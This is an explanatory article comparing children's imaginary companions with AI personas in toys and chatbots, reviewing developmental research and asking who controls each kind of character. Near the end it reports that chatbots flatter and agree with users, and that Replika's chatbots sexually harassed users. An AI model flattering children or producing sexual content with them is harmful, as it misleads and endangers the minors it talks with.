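# Imaginary Companions and AI Personas: Whether Character Play with AI Helps or Harms Children

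## Imaginary companions and AI personas defined

An imaginary companion is a character that a child invents and interacts with regularly over time. Some companions are invisible, and others take the form of a toy or another object. *Imaginary Companions* (Taylor and Mottweiler, 2008) describes an invisible companion named Nobby, a 160-year-old businessman. Between business trips to Portland and Seattle, he would visit the child who had invented him if there was something to "talk over".

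An AI persona is a named character whose words a language model generates, following instructions from a company or a user. One example is Grem, a soft toy from the company Curio that connects to the internet and holds spoken conversations. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, tested Grem and two rival toys for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), using accounts for children aged 6 to 13. Such toys use the child's name and refer back to earlier conversations. Grem's software also produces a written transcript, whereas Nobby is known only from what his family told an interviewer.

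Nobby's inventor made up both sides of every conversation, whereas a child talking with Grem supplies only one side, and a company's software supplies the other and keeps the record. Psychologists have studied companions like Nobby for decades and mostly found them healthy. What AI companies should allow depends partly on how much of that research still applies when the character's words don't come from the child. Character play means any exchange in which an AI system speaks as a character, from a short game of shop to a lasting friendship. Blanket refusal, the strictest policy on character play, is a rule that an AI system will not play any character with a minor for any purpose.

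### What counts as an imaginary companion

In 1934 Margaret Svendsen wrote the definition that later researchers have mostly used or adapted. As Adams, Stanford and Singh (2022) quote it in *Reconceptualizing Imaginary Friends*, the character must be invisible. The child must name it and talk about it to other people, or play with it directly, for at least several months. It must have "an air of reality for the child" but no apparent objective basis. Svendsen excluded children who give a personality to an object.

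The psychologist Paul Harris argued in 2000 that this exclusion was unnecessary. He was interested in pretend play in which a child acts out someone else's part, and a child can do that for a toy bear as well as for an invisible character. Researchers now usually count personified objects, meaning toys or other objects to which a child gives a lasting personality, as imaginary companions. Many keep a separate label, such as "invisible friend", for a companion with no physical prop. The usual reason for the wider definition, given by Davis, Fernyhough and colleagues (2026) in *A cross-national study examining imaginary companions and face pareidolia*, is that both kinds seem to serve similar cognitive functions. One of these may be practice at theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel. Winnie-the-Pooh, a stuffed bear, counts as Christopher Robin's imaginary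 companion on the wider definition but not on Svendsen's.

The wider definition groups together somewhat different relationships. *Children's play with their imaginary companions* (Majors and Baines, 2017) describes a study of 78 preschoolers by Tracy Gleason and colleagues, in which children tended to treat invisible friends as equals but to look after their personified objects. The invisible friends were mostly human and the objects mostly animals. This distinction is relevant to AI because a talking plush toy at first resembles a personified object, while a chatbot on a screen has no body to cuddle or put to bed.

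When a child spends a week as Batman, psychologists call it impersonation, because the child becomes the character instead of talking to it. Harris groups impersonation with imaginary companions and personified objects as "sustained role play", and some researchers even count a role the child plays as an imaginary companion. Majors and Baines cite work by Stephanie Carlson and Marjorie Taylor in which girls were more likely to create companions and boys were more likely to impersonate characters.

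Some children invent an imaginary world, called a paracosm. According to Science Friday's *The Truth About Imaginary Friends*, these worlds can have their own geography, transport systems, governments and holidays, and Taylor's team found them in 17% of about 200 children. An imaginary companion may live in a paracosm, but a child can invent one without having a companion there.

Hallucinations are harder to separate from imaginary companions. Davis and colleagues point out that in both cases a person may interact with someone nobody else can see or hear. Children with companions also tend to detect more speech in ambiguous sounds than other children. In the team's own experiment with 291 British and Chinese adults, those who currently had a companion more often spotted face-like patterns in pictures of objects and scenes. Some of the same perceptual habits may therefore contribute to both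 experiences.

The usual dividing line between them is the fantasy–reality distinction, the ability to tell what is pretended or fictional from what exists. Taylor requires it, treating an adult's ghost as comparable to a child's imaginary companion only if the adult thinks the ghost is imaginary. Adams and colleagues object that this builds a Western assumption into the definition. They cite a researcher who went to India to compare imaginary companions there with American ones. Adults told her that Indian children did not play alone and so had no need to invent friends. The children did speak to invisible companions, but the adults attributed these to a spiritual realm or to memories of a past life. A test based on belief works well enough for the American preschoolers studied in most of the research, but elsewhere it can exclude children whose behaviour looks much the same.

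### How common imaginary companions are

About 65% of children have had an imaginary companion by the age of seven, according to Taylor and Mottweiler. If only invisible friends count, the figure is 37%. The 28-point difference comes from children whose only companions were toys or other props, so Harris's broader definition, which includes them, nearly doubles the count. Majors and Baines attribute the 65% figure to a 2004 study of 100 American children by Taylor and colleagues. With a sample that small, chance could move the figure by about nine points either way.

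A much larger British study found a rate between these. Pearson and colleagues (2001), whose results Majors and Baines report, asked nearly 1,800 children aged 5 to 12, and 46% said they had, or had once had, a companion. Younger children were more likely to report a current companion, with 43% of six-year-olds and 19% of ten-year-olds doing so. The actual drop may be smaller, because some older children answered no and later told the researcher that they did have one.

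Rates also vary by country, but the difference can depend on how companions are defined. *Prevalence of Imaginary Companions in Children* (Moriguchi and Todo, 2018) is a meta-analysis of studies of children under 12. Children in Western countries were more likely than Japanese children to report invisible friends, by a factor of up to ten according to Davis and colleagues. When Moriguchi and Todo counted every kind of companion, however, the total did not differ across cultures. A researcher using Svendsen's definition would therefore conclude that Japanese children rarely have companions, even though by the wider definition they have about as many as other children, mostly toys.

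Personified objects were also more common than invisible friends in a study of five- and six-year-olds in China, where 26.1% had the former and 13.9% the latter. Some differences between countries remain even when both kinds of companion are counted. Among the adults whom Davis and colleagues questioned, 55.7% of the British and 39.5% of the Chinese remembered having had either kind in childhood. These were volunteers recalling events from years earlier, so the comparison is a loose one. Adams and colleagues cite interviews with 443 children aged 4 to 8 in four countries, in which rates ranged from 5% in Nepal to 34% in the Dominican Republic. These figures support little more than the conclusion that imaginary companions are common in many places.

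### How an AI persona works

The character a child hears in an AI toy is the output of several pieces of software working in sequence. Products differ in their details, but a typical exchange goes like this:

1. The toy's microphone records the child, and software turns the speech into text. With a chatbot, the child usually types.
2. The company's software assembles a longer text that the child never sees. It opens with hidden instructions, which engineers call a system prompt. These might give the character's name, a cheerful manner, a love of space and a list of subjects to avoid. After them come stored notes from earlier conversations (the child's name, say, and the death of a hamster), then the recent conversation, and finally the child's new sentence.
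3. A language model generates a reply to fit all of this. The model is a program that engineers have trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict which words come next.
4. Further software may check the reply for unsuitable content. It then turns the text into speech and stores a record of the exchange.

No single part of this is the character. With different instructions, the same model could play a pirate or a fractions tutor. The memory is also separate from the model, which in a typical design retains nothing about the child between conversations. The character seems to remember the hamster because the software gives the model the note again. If someone deletes the note, the character will no longer seem to remember the hamster.

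The company can therefore change the character without touching the toy, by rewriting the instructions, replacing the model, erasing the memory or switching off the service. Common Sense Media found that most AI toys store their data on remote computers, and that some toys whose makers advertise constant companionship limit free use to 30 hours a month. Some chatbot services let users write a character's instructions, so a child can help create the character, as with an imaginary companion, although the model still composes its lines.

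*Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026), an article from the American think tank Brookings, offers the rule of thumb that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy" and argues that AI toys often break it. The percentages mean little as measurements, but they describe the contrast between AI toys and Nobby, who came entirely from the child.

Children also love characters written by adults, such as those on television. A parasocial relationship is a person's lasting, one-sided bond with a media figure or character who does not know them. The term only partly fits a child's bond with an AI persona. A company shapes the persona, as a studio shapes a cartoon character, but the persona responds to the individual child and its software stores notes about them.

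### Three forms of AI persona and how many children use them

Children meet AI personas in three main forms. An AI toy is a physical toy that uses a language model to hold open-ended conversations. A companion chatbot, such as Character.AI or PolyBuzz, is a chatbot that its maker offers mainly for friendship, emotional support or romance. A general assistant such as ChatGPT can also play a character when someone asks it to ("pretend you're a dragon"), and this persona may last only five minutes before the assistant goes back to helping with homework.

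The best recent figures on AI toy ownership come from the United States. Robb and Mann (2026) surveyed 1,004 parents of children aged 8 or under in December 2025 for *AI in the Toy Box*. Among parents with a child aged 5 to 8, 19% already owned an AI toy or similar children's device, compared with 12% of those with a child under 5. The survey instructions excluded general voice assistants such as Alexa.

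The British Standards Institution's *Half of children have AI toys despite safety concerns* (2026) reports a far higher figure for Britain, based on a survey of 1,000 parents. However, The Independent's *Half of UK children own AI toys despite parental safety fears* (2026) explains that this figure covers children up to 16 and includes learning devices such as smart tablets. That makes it a poor measure of how many young children have a talking companion, and the American numbers are a better guide.

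Of these forms, companion chatbots have the weakest data for this age group. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*, Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026) used records from a parental monitoring app, rather than anyone's memory, to study 6,488 American children and teenagers. Between September 2024 and April 2025, 20.5% of those aged 10 to 12 used a generative AI app, as did 9.4% of those aged 8 or 9 and 5.6% of those aged 4 to 7. These figures cover all generative AI apps, not just companion chatbots.

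The paper's counts for individual apps combine all ages from 4 to 17. Of the 17 apps with at least ten users, seven were marketed for companionship by their makers. PolyBuzz reached 2.7% of the sample and Character.AI 2.0%. The users of all seven add up to about 6.5% of the sample, which is an upper limit because some children may have used more than one. The share among under-13s is probably lower, since younger children used AI apps less overall, but that is an inference from the totals.

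General assistants reach many more children. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Among those aged 9 to 12, 58% had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and 17% used AI of some kind every day. This is nearly three times the rate that Maheux and colleagues observed in a similar age group. Part of the gap is probably due to growth over the intervening year or so. The methods also differed, because the monitoring app recorded only a child's own devices, while 47% of the 9- to 12-year-old AI users in the survey used AI on a school device and 37% on a shared family one.

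The survey had no questions about role play, which isn't the same as using a chatbot, but it did cover conversations that come close. Of the AI users aged 9 to 12, 29% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI, or a little under a quarter of all children that age, and 35% of the users had practised conversations or social skills. There are signs of the same habit in China. 虎嗅网's *AI，正在替你“养”孩子* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu, cites a 2025 survey of 8,563 pupils in which primary pupils were more likely than older pupils to chat with AI or confide in it.

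Children's messages to AI apps come closest to a direct measure of character play. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) classified the messages that 3,363 young users of the same monitoring app sent to AI apps between January and September 2025. The study counted each day a child used a particular app as one unit. Across all ages, 9% of these units included imaginative role play with no romantic or sexual content. Among users younger than 12, 6% to 14% included romantic role play and 11% to 19% included sexual role play, depending on age. Both were more common than among 16- and 17-year-olds. Companion apps had the highest rates, but more than 450 of the young people had also talked to ChatGPT as a friend.

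Those percentages describe days of use, not children, so a few heavy users can raise them substantially. The age data are also less reliable for the youngest users. Only 98 users were under 10, and eight of them were listed as one year old, which suggests that some parents mistyped a birth year or that someone older was using the device. The direction of any sampling bias is also unclear, because parents who pay for monitoring may supervise more closely than most, but some may have bought the app because their child was already taking risks.

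## Whether imaginary companions benefit children

### The old clinical worry

Until the 1990s, many clinicians treated an imaginary companion as a cause for concern. They tended to see it as a child's response to rejection, loneliness or neglect, and some thought it might be an early sign of mental illness. Researchers have since abandoned the idea that companions predict mental illness, according to *Imaginary Companions, Inner Speech, and Auditory Verbal Hallucinations*.

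The original mistake was probably due partly to sampling. Clinicians mostly hear about the companions of children already referred for help, so companions and troubles will seem linked even if they aren't in the wider population. Adults also miss many ordinary companions. For *Children with Imaginary Companions Focus on Mental Characteristics*, Davis, Meins and Fernyhough (2014) interviewed 159 British five-year-olds at school. Sixty-eight described a companion, but only 34 of their mothers confirmed it. Several of the children whose mothers didn't confirm it explained that the companion was a secret.

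Research also gives little support to the idea that companions replace the friends a child can't make. In one of the earlier studies that Davis and colleagues review, children reported treating a companion much as they treated a friend who liked them back. First-born children are more likely than others to have companions (Davis, Simon and colleagues, 2018, *Imaginary Companions in Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder*), so a shortage of playmates at home, which is common and not a sign of a disorder, may be part of the reason some children have them.

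### Companions and theory of mind

Taylor and Carlson (1997), in *The Relation between Individual Differences in Fantasy and Theory of Mind*, proposed that companions might help because a child who decides what an invisible friend thinks and wants is practising how to think about minds. To look for a link, they interviewed 152 three- and four-year-olds about their companions and the characters they liked to impersonate, then gave them several theory-of-mind tests. In one, the child saw a whole picture, the experimenter covered most of it, and the child had to judge whether a newcomer could tell what it showed. Another used a container with unexpected contents to check whether the child understood that somebody can hold a false belief. In a third, the child had to say what an object looked like and what it really was.

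Children whose play involved a lot of fantasy scored higher on these tests than those whose play involved little. Among the four-year-olds, having an imaginary companion by itself accounted for part of the difference in scores.

The effect seems to have been modest. In *The Impact of Pretend Play on Children's Development*, Lillard, Lerner and colleagues (2012) report a correlation of 0.23 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) between theory of mind and one of Taylor and Carlson's other measures of pretending. They also object that the analysis did not control for age, which matters because pretending and theory of mind both increase with age. This objection applies less to the result for the four-year-olds alone.

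Three years later, Taylor, Carlson and colleagues (2004) retested 100 of the same children for *The characteristics and correlates of fantasy in school-age children*. The children still played with companions about as much as preschoolers do. But those with companions were no better than the others at understanding emotions, as Severson and Woodard (2018) point out in *Imagining Others' Minds*. Children who readily impersonated other people and characters did better.

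Davis and colleagues (2014) found a clear difference between children with and without imaginary companions on one measure and no difference on the others. A researcher asked each five-year-old to describe a best friend. Someone who didn't know which children had companions then sorted the descriptions into those about the friend's mind ("He's kind when I hurt myself") and those about behaviour, appearance or anything else. On average, 29.6% of the descriptions from children with companions were about the mind, compared with 12.6% from the other children. The gap remained after the team allowed for vocabulary, family background and sex.

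However, the two groups scored almost the same on six standard theory of mind tasks, 4.2 and 4.0 out of 6. Mothers and teachers also reported no reliable difference in how considerate the children were or in their emotional and behavioural difficulties. Davis and colleagues interpret this as a gap between competence and performance. In their view, children with companions may know no more about minds than their classmates, but think about minds more readily when describing a person.

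Some other experiments fit that interpretation. In one by Roby and Kidd, a child described one of four similar pictures of, say, a clown so that an adult behind a barrier could pick it out. Children with companions were better at mentioning the one detail that distinguished the picture, such as a green collar. They did no better than other children when they had to choose a picture from a description. In another study, children with companions told richer stories than children without companions who had similar language skills.

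Results on standard tests of theory of mind remain mixed. A 2016 study by Giménez-Dasí and colleagues found an advantage for children with companions, as Taylor and Carlson had, but Davis and colleagues list three studies that found none, including their own from 2014. The studies used different tests, which may explain some of the disagreement. So far, the evidence that having a companion is linked to how readily children use what they know about other people's minds is stronger than the evidence that it is linked to how much they know.

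### Autistic children with companions

If companions give children social practice, they might be especially useful to autistic children, who often have fewer chances to practise with other people. *Autistic children who create imaginary companions* (Davis, Slater and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 124 parents of autistic children aged 5 to 12. About 49% said their child had created a companion. These parents rated their children higher than the other parents did on theory of mind (65.6 against 56.0, on a scale from 21 to 84) and social skills (88.3 against 72.0, on a scale from 35 to 140). Differences in communication ability did not account for the gaps. Children with companions had about as many close friends as the rest but were more interested in making friends.

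The differences are large, but the study's design makes them hard to interpret. The same parent answered every question and the children took no tests, so the association could arise simply because some parents think of their child as imaginative and sociable. Judging from the published statistics, each main comparison also used fewer than 45 of the 124 families, presumably because many answers were missing.

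The 49% figure also warrants caution. In the 2018 study by Davis and colleagues, only 16% of parents of autistic children reported a companion, compared with 45% of parents of typically developing children. Many of the children in the later survey were older, so they had had more years to invent one. The parents in that survey also came from Facebook support groups and a paid survey site, and may not be typical.

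### Whether the skill or the companion comes first

Even a reliable correlation would not establish the cause. Davis, King and colleagues (2022) set out the possibilities in *When my mummy and daddy aren't looking at me*. Playing with a companion might improve a child's social understanding, children who already understand people well might be more likely to invent companions, or some third factor might encourage both. The first two could both be true, with early skill leading a child to invent a companion and play with that companion building more skill.

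In *Goal Attribution toward Non-Human Objects during Infancy Predicts Imaginary Companion Status*, Moriguchi, Kanakogi and colleagues (2016) looked for early skill by showing 19 infants, aged between 4 and 10.5 months, videos in which a human hand or a mechanical claw reached for one of two toys. An eye tracker recorded whether the infant looked at the toy before the hand or claw arrived. An early look suggests that the infant attributes a goal to the hand or claw, expecting it to reach for that toy. When the children turned four, their parents filled in a questionnaire about imaginary companions.

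Infants who looked ahead of the claw tended to have more kinds of companion at four. The standardised coefficient, which is roughly comparable to a correlation, was 0.57 after adjusting for the infants' ages. For the human hand it was close to zero. The pattern is plausible because most of the companions were toy animals, and an infant who sees a purpose in a claw may later find it easy to see a personality in a stuffed panda. Severson and Woodard similarly found that, among 90 children aged 5, 7 and 9, those who often played with an invisible friend were the most inclined to attribute thoughts and feelings to technology and inanimate nature.

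But the study followed only 19 infants, and only four had no companion at age four. The 95% interval for the claw result runs from 0.17 to 0.89, so the true relationship could range from weak to very strong. The study also relied on parents to report companions, and the British interviews suggest that parents can miss half of them.

Other long-term studies offer mixed evidence. Motoshima and colleagues found that parents who talked more about mental states to their infants were more likely to have a child who later had a companion. The talk may build social skill, which then leads to a companion, or it may encourage each separately. Lillard and Kavanaugh, however, found in 2014 that children with companions at age three later did better on false-belief tests. That result is consistent with companions helping, although they were not the study's main subject.

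An experiment could separate these explanations, but researchers can't assign children to have a companion, or even predict which children will invent one. Davis and colleagues therefore tried teaching children to invent companions. They recruited nine children aged four to six who, as far as their parents knew, had never had one, and met them in the school library. At the first session, a researcher encouraged each child to invent a companion and give it traits. In later sessions, the children introduced their companions to one another, drew them and talked to them on a toy phone.

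After 12 weeks all nine children reported a companion, and seven still had one six months later. One companion, a rainbow horse named Rosie with an ice-cream cone on her head, joined a family of three as the fourth player in Ludo. The new companions resembled those that nine other children had invented unprompted, except that more of them were animals. With so few children and no untreated group, the study can't show whether having a companion improved anything. It suggests that a proper trial is feasible, provided the children weren't just saying what they thought an encouraging adult wanted to hear.

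### Three models of pretend play

For pretend play in general there is much more experimental work. The review by Lillard and colleagues compares this work with three models that the psychologist Peter Smith had distinguished:

- Pretend play is necessary for the best development. Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist, held a version of this view. A child who uses a banana as a phone has to set aside what the banana really is, and Vygotsky thought that children learn abstract thought this way. If he was right, children who pretend more should consistently do better, even after researchers allow for other influences such as intelligence. Teaching children to pretend should also improve their skills.
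- Pretend play is one route among several. On this model, which Smith favoured, children who pretend more should usually do better, but so should children who get something else that works, such as adults who talk with them about feelings. Training in the alternative should help as much as training in pretence, or more.
- Pretend play is a by-product of whatever really drives development. Suppose that adults who talk a lot about feelings also happen to encourage pretending, and that only the talk helps. Pretending will then go with better theory of mind in some studies and not in others, depending on whether the talk came with it. The talk itself will predict theory of mind consistently. Jean Piaget's view was close to this, since he took pretence mainly as a sign of how far a child's thinking had developed.

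Lillard and colleagues found little support for the claim that pretend play is necessary. Several early experiments reported gains from play training, but the gains disappeared when other researchers repeated the work with testers who did not know which children had the training. In some studies, the play group also got far more adult attention, up to four times as much in one case. Other studies trained children on tasks very similar to the final test.

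The evidence on reasoning suggested that pretence is one of several ways to improve it, since other ways of presenting a problem worked as well. The evidence on language, storytelling and the regulation of emotion was too limited to favour any one of the models. For theory of mind, two long-term studies had conflicting results. In one, acting out roles at 33 months predicted better theory of mind at 40 months. In the other, earlier theory of mind predicted later pretend play but not the reverse.

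Nicolopoulou and Ilgaz, in *What do we know about pretend play and narrative development*, objected that the review was too dismissive of experiments in which play had improved children's storytelling. Harris and Jalloul (2013), in *Running on Empty*, compared pretend play to petrol, since a car runs as well on a little as on a full tank and stops only when the tank is empty. If development works like that, pretending could be essential and still correlate poorly with developmental outcomes, because almost every child does enough of it. This is a fair reply, but it makes the claim that pretending is essential very hard to test, and it gives no reason to expect that more pretending would help an ordinary child.

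The necessity model looks clearly wrong for imaginary companions. A third or more of children never have one, and in the 2014 study, five-year-olds without companions did about as well on theory of mind as those with them. None of the companion studies so far can distinguish between the two remaining models.

### What trials of pretend play found

Researchers have designed several newer trials to avoid the old weaknesses. Some test executive functions, the mental skills that let a child hold information in mind, resist an impulse or switch between rules. *A head taller* (Constien, Moran and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these. In the first, from 2016, preschoolers who did five weeks of pretend play improved in working memory compared with children in two other groups, but not in resisting impulses. In a larger repeat in 2020, only children from middle-class families showed gains.

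*The impact of social pretend play on preschoolers' social development* (Jaggy, Kalkusch and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 27 Swiss playgroups to three conditions. The 211 children were about three and a half on average. In some groups, a tutor actively supported the children's pretend play and supplied role-play materials. Others got only the materials, and the rest carried on as usual. The playgroups' educators reported that social behaviour and relations with other children improved most in the tutored groups, but the researchers' standardised tests of social understanding and emotional skills showed no such effect. The educators presumably knew which groups had a tutor, so their ratings are open to the same bias that undermined the older experiments, though the tests may also miss changes that are obvious in a playgroup.

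The earlier trials that Jaggy and colleagues summarise had results that were just as mixed. Goldstein and Lerner gave four-year-olds from poorer families half an hour of dramatic play three times a week for eight weeks. The children's emotional self-control improved, but their theory of mind and their willingness to help or comfort others did not. Qu and colleagues found gains in theory of mind after only four 45-minute sessions. Hermann found better social behaviour in a study of 53 children, but not in a sounder second study.

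*The Effect of Pretend Play on Children's Social Competence* (2026) reports on the largest of these social trials, which included 333 children aged 3 to 7 in 15 schools. Researchers randomly assigned whole schools to either eight weeks of social pretend play or a control group, and found no significant effect on the children's social understanding or on how they behaved during play. Because they assigned schools rather than individual children, the trial was less sensitive than 333 children would suggest. It could have missed a small benefit, though it was less likely to have missed a large one.

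Pooling the studies gives a more consistent picture of the correlations but doesn't show what causes them. Constien and colleagues combined 26 studies of 2,915 children and found a correlation of 0.17 between pretend play and executive functions, which means differences in one account for about 3% of the differences in the other. The correlation was stronger when adults rated the children's executive functions on a questionnaire than when the children did a task.

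In *The Value of Pretend Play for Social Competence in Early Childhood*, Smits-van der Nat, van der Wilt and colleagues (2024) combined 34 studies of 2,952 children and found a positive link between pretend play and social competence. Smits-van der Nat describes the link as small in *From imagination to reality*. It was stronger in studies that measured how well children pretended than in studies that measured how much they pretended. This could mean that richer play improves social competence or, more simply, that socially skilled children are better at pretending.

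None of these trials assigned anyone an imaginary companion. They mostly tested group play that an adult organised for a few weeks, whereas a companion may last for years, often without the parents knowing. Smits-van der Nat and colleagues excluded studies of companions because they relied on interviews and questionnaires instead of observed play. The trials are therefore indirect evidence. They weaken the general argument that pretending must be good for social development, but a lasting companion could still have effects that a few weeks of group play does not.

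### Companions as a way of coping

Some of the benefits children describe are emotional. Yazdi Panah, Zareei Mahmoodabadi and Dehghani (2023), in *The role of imaginary companion in the life of only children*, interviewed 34 only children aged 6 to 9 in Mashhad, Iran, all of whom had companions. Many used them to relieve loneliness or boredom. A six-year-old boy said his companion, Reza, first came after a frightening accident on a bridge. A seven-year-old girl went to her room and talked to her companion when her parents argued.

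The same children also said that some companions frightened them at night or nagged them, and a few said they became worried or low when a companion did not appear. Yazdi Panah and colleagues had no comparison group, so the interviews can't establish whether these children coped better than they would have without a companion. The interviews do show why a child might value a companion that has no measurable effect on theory of mind.

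Coping may also explain why some children with real problems have imaginary companions. Taylor, Hulette and Dishion (2010), in *Longitudinal outcomes of young high risk adolescents*, studied 152 American middle-school pupils at high risk of developing problem behaviour. Only 13 had a companion at the time, 31 had had one in the past, and 108 never had. The 13 were unpopular with their classmates, and their parents reported more problem behaviour than other parents did, but these pupils also used more positive ways of coping.

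By the end of high school, those 13 pupils were doing better than the others on a combined measure of adjustment, although a clinician who met them in middle school might well have thought the companions were a bad sign. The companions may have helped them through a difficult period, or pupils with the imagination to keep a companion at that age may have had other strengths. With 13 pupils, a few unusual cases could also have produced the result. The result is good evidence against assuming that an adolescent with a companion is heading for trouble, but much weaker evidence that the companion caused the improvement.

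Research on adults gives some reason for caution. In *Adult report of childhood imaginary companions and adversity*, Davis, Webster and colleagues (2019) asked adults about their childhoods and about prodromal symptoms, mild experiences of the kind that can precede psychosis. Adults who remembered a companion reported more hallucination-like experiences but no more of the other symptoms. Childhood adversity predicted every type of symptom and statistically explained at least part of the link with companions. These results are consistent with children inventing companions in response to hardship that also affects them later. They fall well short of showing that companions cause psychosis, particularly since the adults were relying on memory.

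Relying on memory is also a problem for the favourable adult studies. In *Imaginary Companions in Childhood*, adults who remembered a companion did better than others at imagining a scene in detail. They may have been imaginative children who grew into imaginative adults, and imaginative adults may also be better at remembering companions.

### How strong the case is

The best-supported conclusion is that imaginary companions are common and, for the great majority of children, harmless. Parents have no reason to discourage a companion merely because it exists, though a child who is distressed by one, or who invented one during a crisis, may need help with the distress or the crisis. There is moderately good evidence that children with companions tend to have certain strengths, and it is strongest for the habit of describing people by what they think and feel. The evidence that companions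 cause those strengths is weak, and a trial that built on the work with the nine children in Yorkshire could easily strengthen it or weaken it further.

Nobody has shown that imaginary companions cause the benefits associated with them, so a company can't use those benefits to justify a talking toy. Even if the companions do cause them, Taylor and Carlson's proposed explanation depends on the child working out what the companion thinks and wants, and with an AI persona, a language model supplies much of that.

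## Who controls an imaginary companion and who controls an AI persona

Roughly speaking, a child controls an imaginary companion and a company controls an AI persona, since Nobby's words came from a child and Grem's came from a company's software. But many children would not say they control their companions, because their companions disobey them.

### Companions that disobey

The children Taylor and Mottweiler interviewed often described imaginary companions who argued, gave orders, talked too loudly and would not share, although adults tend to expect a made-up friend to be loyal and agreeable. One child complained, "She hits me on the head and puts yogurt in my hair." Some companions turned up when they liked and stayed away when the child wanted them.

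*The Illusion of Independent Agency* (Taylor, Hodges and Kohányi, 2003) describes a man who remembered two invisible boys, Hood and Bing, from when he was between three and five. Hood was an ordinary playmate, much like the boy himself. Bing was cleverer and funnier than either of them, and often too busy to play. The boy spent much of his time with Hood wondering what Bing was doing and whether he would come. Bing sounds harder to control than a chatbot, which replies when a child sends it a message.

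It isn't clear how many companions are like this. Some children seem to enjoy having a companion who always does what they want. *The bully in my mind*, an interview study of 107 children aged 3 to 8, examined bad relationships with companions because earlier researchers had not specifically studied them.

Taylor and her co-authors looked to novelists for an explanation, since they also spend years with invented people and can describe the experience better than young children can. Many novelists say their characters resist them. J. K. Rowling told an interviewer that, six months into writing her first book, she wondered about making Harry Potter a girl and found it was too late. The researchers call this the illusion of independent agency, in which the creator of a character experiences it as having thoughts, words or actions of its own.

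To find out how common the illusion is, they used advertisements that didn't mention it to recruit 50 people who had written fiction for at least five years. Only 17 had published anything. An interviewer asked each writer to pick a vivid character and explain how it had developed, then asked increasingly pointed questions, including whether the character had ever seemed to be writing the story while the writer simply listened. Two of the researchers searched the transcripts for the illusion and found at least one instance for 46 of the 50 writers, although the experience was slight for 22 of those and extensive for only five.

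People tend to say yes to pointed questions, so the 92% figure may be too high. The team's pilot study avoided this problem because it drew on a website for writers that had not mentioned the illusion when it asked users how they brought characters to life. About a quarter of the 328 techniques they offered involved watching the characters or talking with them. OnFiction (2008), a site on the psychology of fiction, describes similar reports from famous writers. When interviewers for *The Paris Review* asked 33 of them whether they made discoveries while writing, 30 said they did, and these discoveries included characters behaving unexpectedly.

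Taylor and colleagues suggest that the illusion comes from practice. A learner driver has to think about every gear change, but an experienced driver barely notices them. Someone who imagines the same character every day may likewise stop noticing the effort of making up its lines, so the lines seem to come by themselves. Published writers scored higher for the illusion than unpublished ones, as this explanation predicts, but the difference was small enough that it might be due to chance. The study did not test the explanation on children.

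People who have never written a novel also know a milder version of the experience. In a later survey of writers, described by Medical Xpress (2020), one compared hearing a character to looking at a dress in a shop window and hearing "your mum's voice" warn that it won't wash. The mother is absent, but the writer knows her well enough to produce the remark without trying.

A person can therefore feel that a character is independent while controlling it completely. Taylor and colleagues compare the illusion to dowsing, in which the dowser's hands move a rod that seems to twitch by itself. Bing's jokes could surprise the boy, but the boy had made them up. Bing could not use a word the boy had never come across, repeat his secrets to a stranger or try to sell him anything. Rowling could have typed "Harriet" at any time, and only her sense of the character stopped her.

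Children may overestimate their control over a chatbot character. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) points out that chatbots tend to flatter and agree with their users, who can correct replies they dislike. This can make a child feel firmly in charge, even though a company sets the character's limits, stores its memory and can switch it off.

### Six questions about control

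It is more useful to ask separately who produces the words, whose goals shape them, who remembers the conversations, who else hears them, who can change the character and who can end it. The table lists the answers for seven kinds of companion. The teddy bear is a personified object, and the two AI rows describe typical products.

| Companion | Who produces the words | Whose goals shape them | Who remembers | Who else hears | Who can change the character | Who can end it |
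|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible friend | The child | The child's | The child | Anyone the child tells, or who overhears | The child | The child |
| Teddy bear | The child | The child's | The child | Anyone in the room | The child | The child, or someone who takes the bear away |
| Puppet voiced by a parent | The parent | The parent's | Parent and child | The parent and anyone in the room | The parent, often at the child's request | Parent or child |
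| Human playmate | The playmate | The playmate's | Both children | Anyone nearby, and anyone the playmate tells | The playmate | Either child, or their parents |
| Storybook character | The author | The author's and publisher's | The child | Whoever reads aloud | The author, before publication; the child, in later play | The child, by losing interest |
| AI toy | A language model under the company's instructions | The company's, and partly the child's | The child and the company's computers | The company, and parents if it shares transcripts | The company | The child, a parent or the company |
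| Companion chatbot | A language model under instructions from the company and often a user | The company's, the character designer's and the child's | The child and the company's computers | The company, and possibly a later owner | The company, and partly the user | The child, a parent, the company or a court |

The chatbot is the most complicated case. Character.AI users create characters and publish them for other people to talk to (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The instructions behind a child's favourite pirate may therefore come from a stranger who does not work for the company. The child also has some part in writing the character, because what the child says affects every reply.

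Taylor, Cartwright and Carlson (1993), in *A Developmental Investigation of Children's Imaginary Companions*, interviewed 12 four-year-olds who had imaginary companions and saw them again about seven months later. The children's descriptions of their companions were as stable over that time as their descriptions of real friends. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a young child can keep a character consistent for months without a written record.

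### Creators' control in novels, video games and chatbots

The storybook and chatbot rows differ most in what the creator can do after a child has met the character. Voinea and colleagues, most of whom work at Oxford, examine that difference in detail. They treat talking to a chatbot as a way of engaging with fiction and compare chatbots with novels and video games to decide who is responsible when the fiction leads to harm.

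A novelist has complete control over the text until publication and almost none afterwards. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, people reported more suicides among young men. Goethe could not change the copies people already owned, or see how anyone was reading them.

A game developer writes the rules and the setting but leaves many choices to the players. The developer can also release updates and watch how people behave. Riot Games, for example, analyses data from its game *League of Legends* to detect abusive players and intervene automatically.

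A chatbot company has the least control over a character's exact words, because each user steers the conversation. But it chooses the character's starting personality and limits what the software may produce. It can also monitor individual conversations and change the character at any time. When the company behind the companion app Replika found that its chatbots were sexually harassing users, it reduced their capacity for erotic role play.

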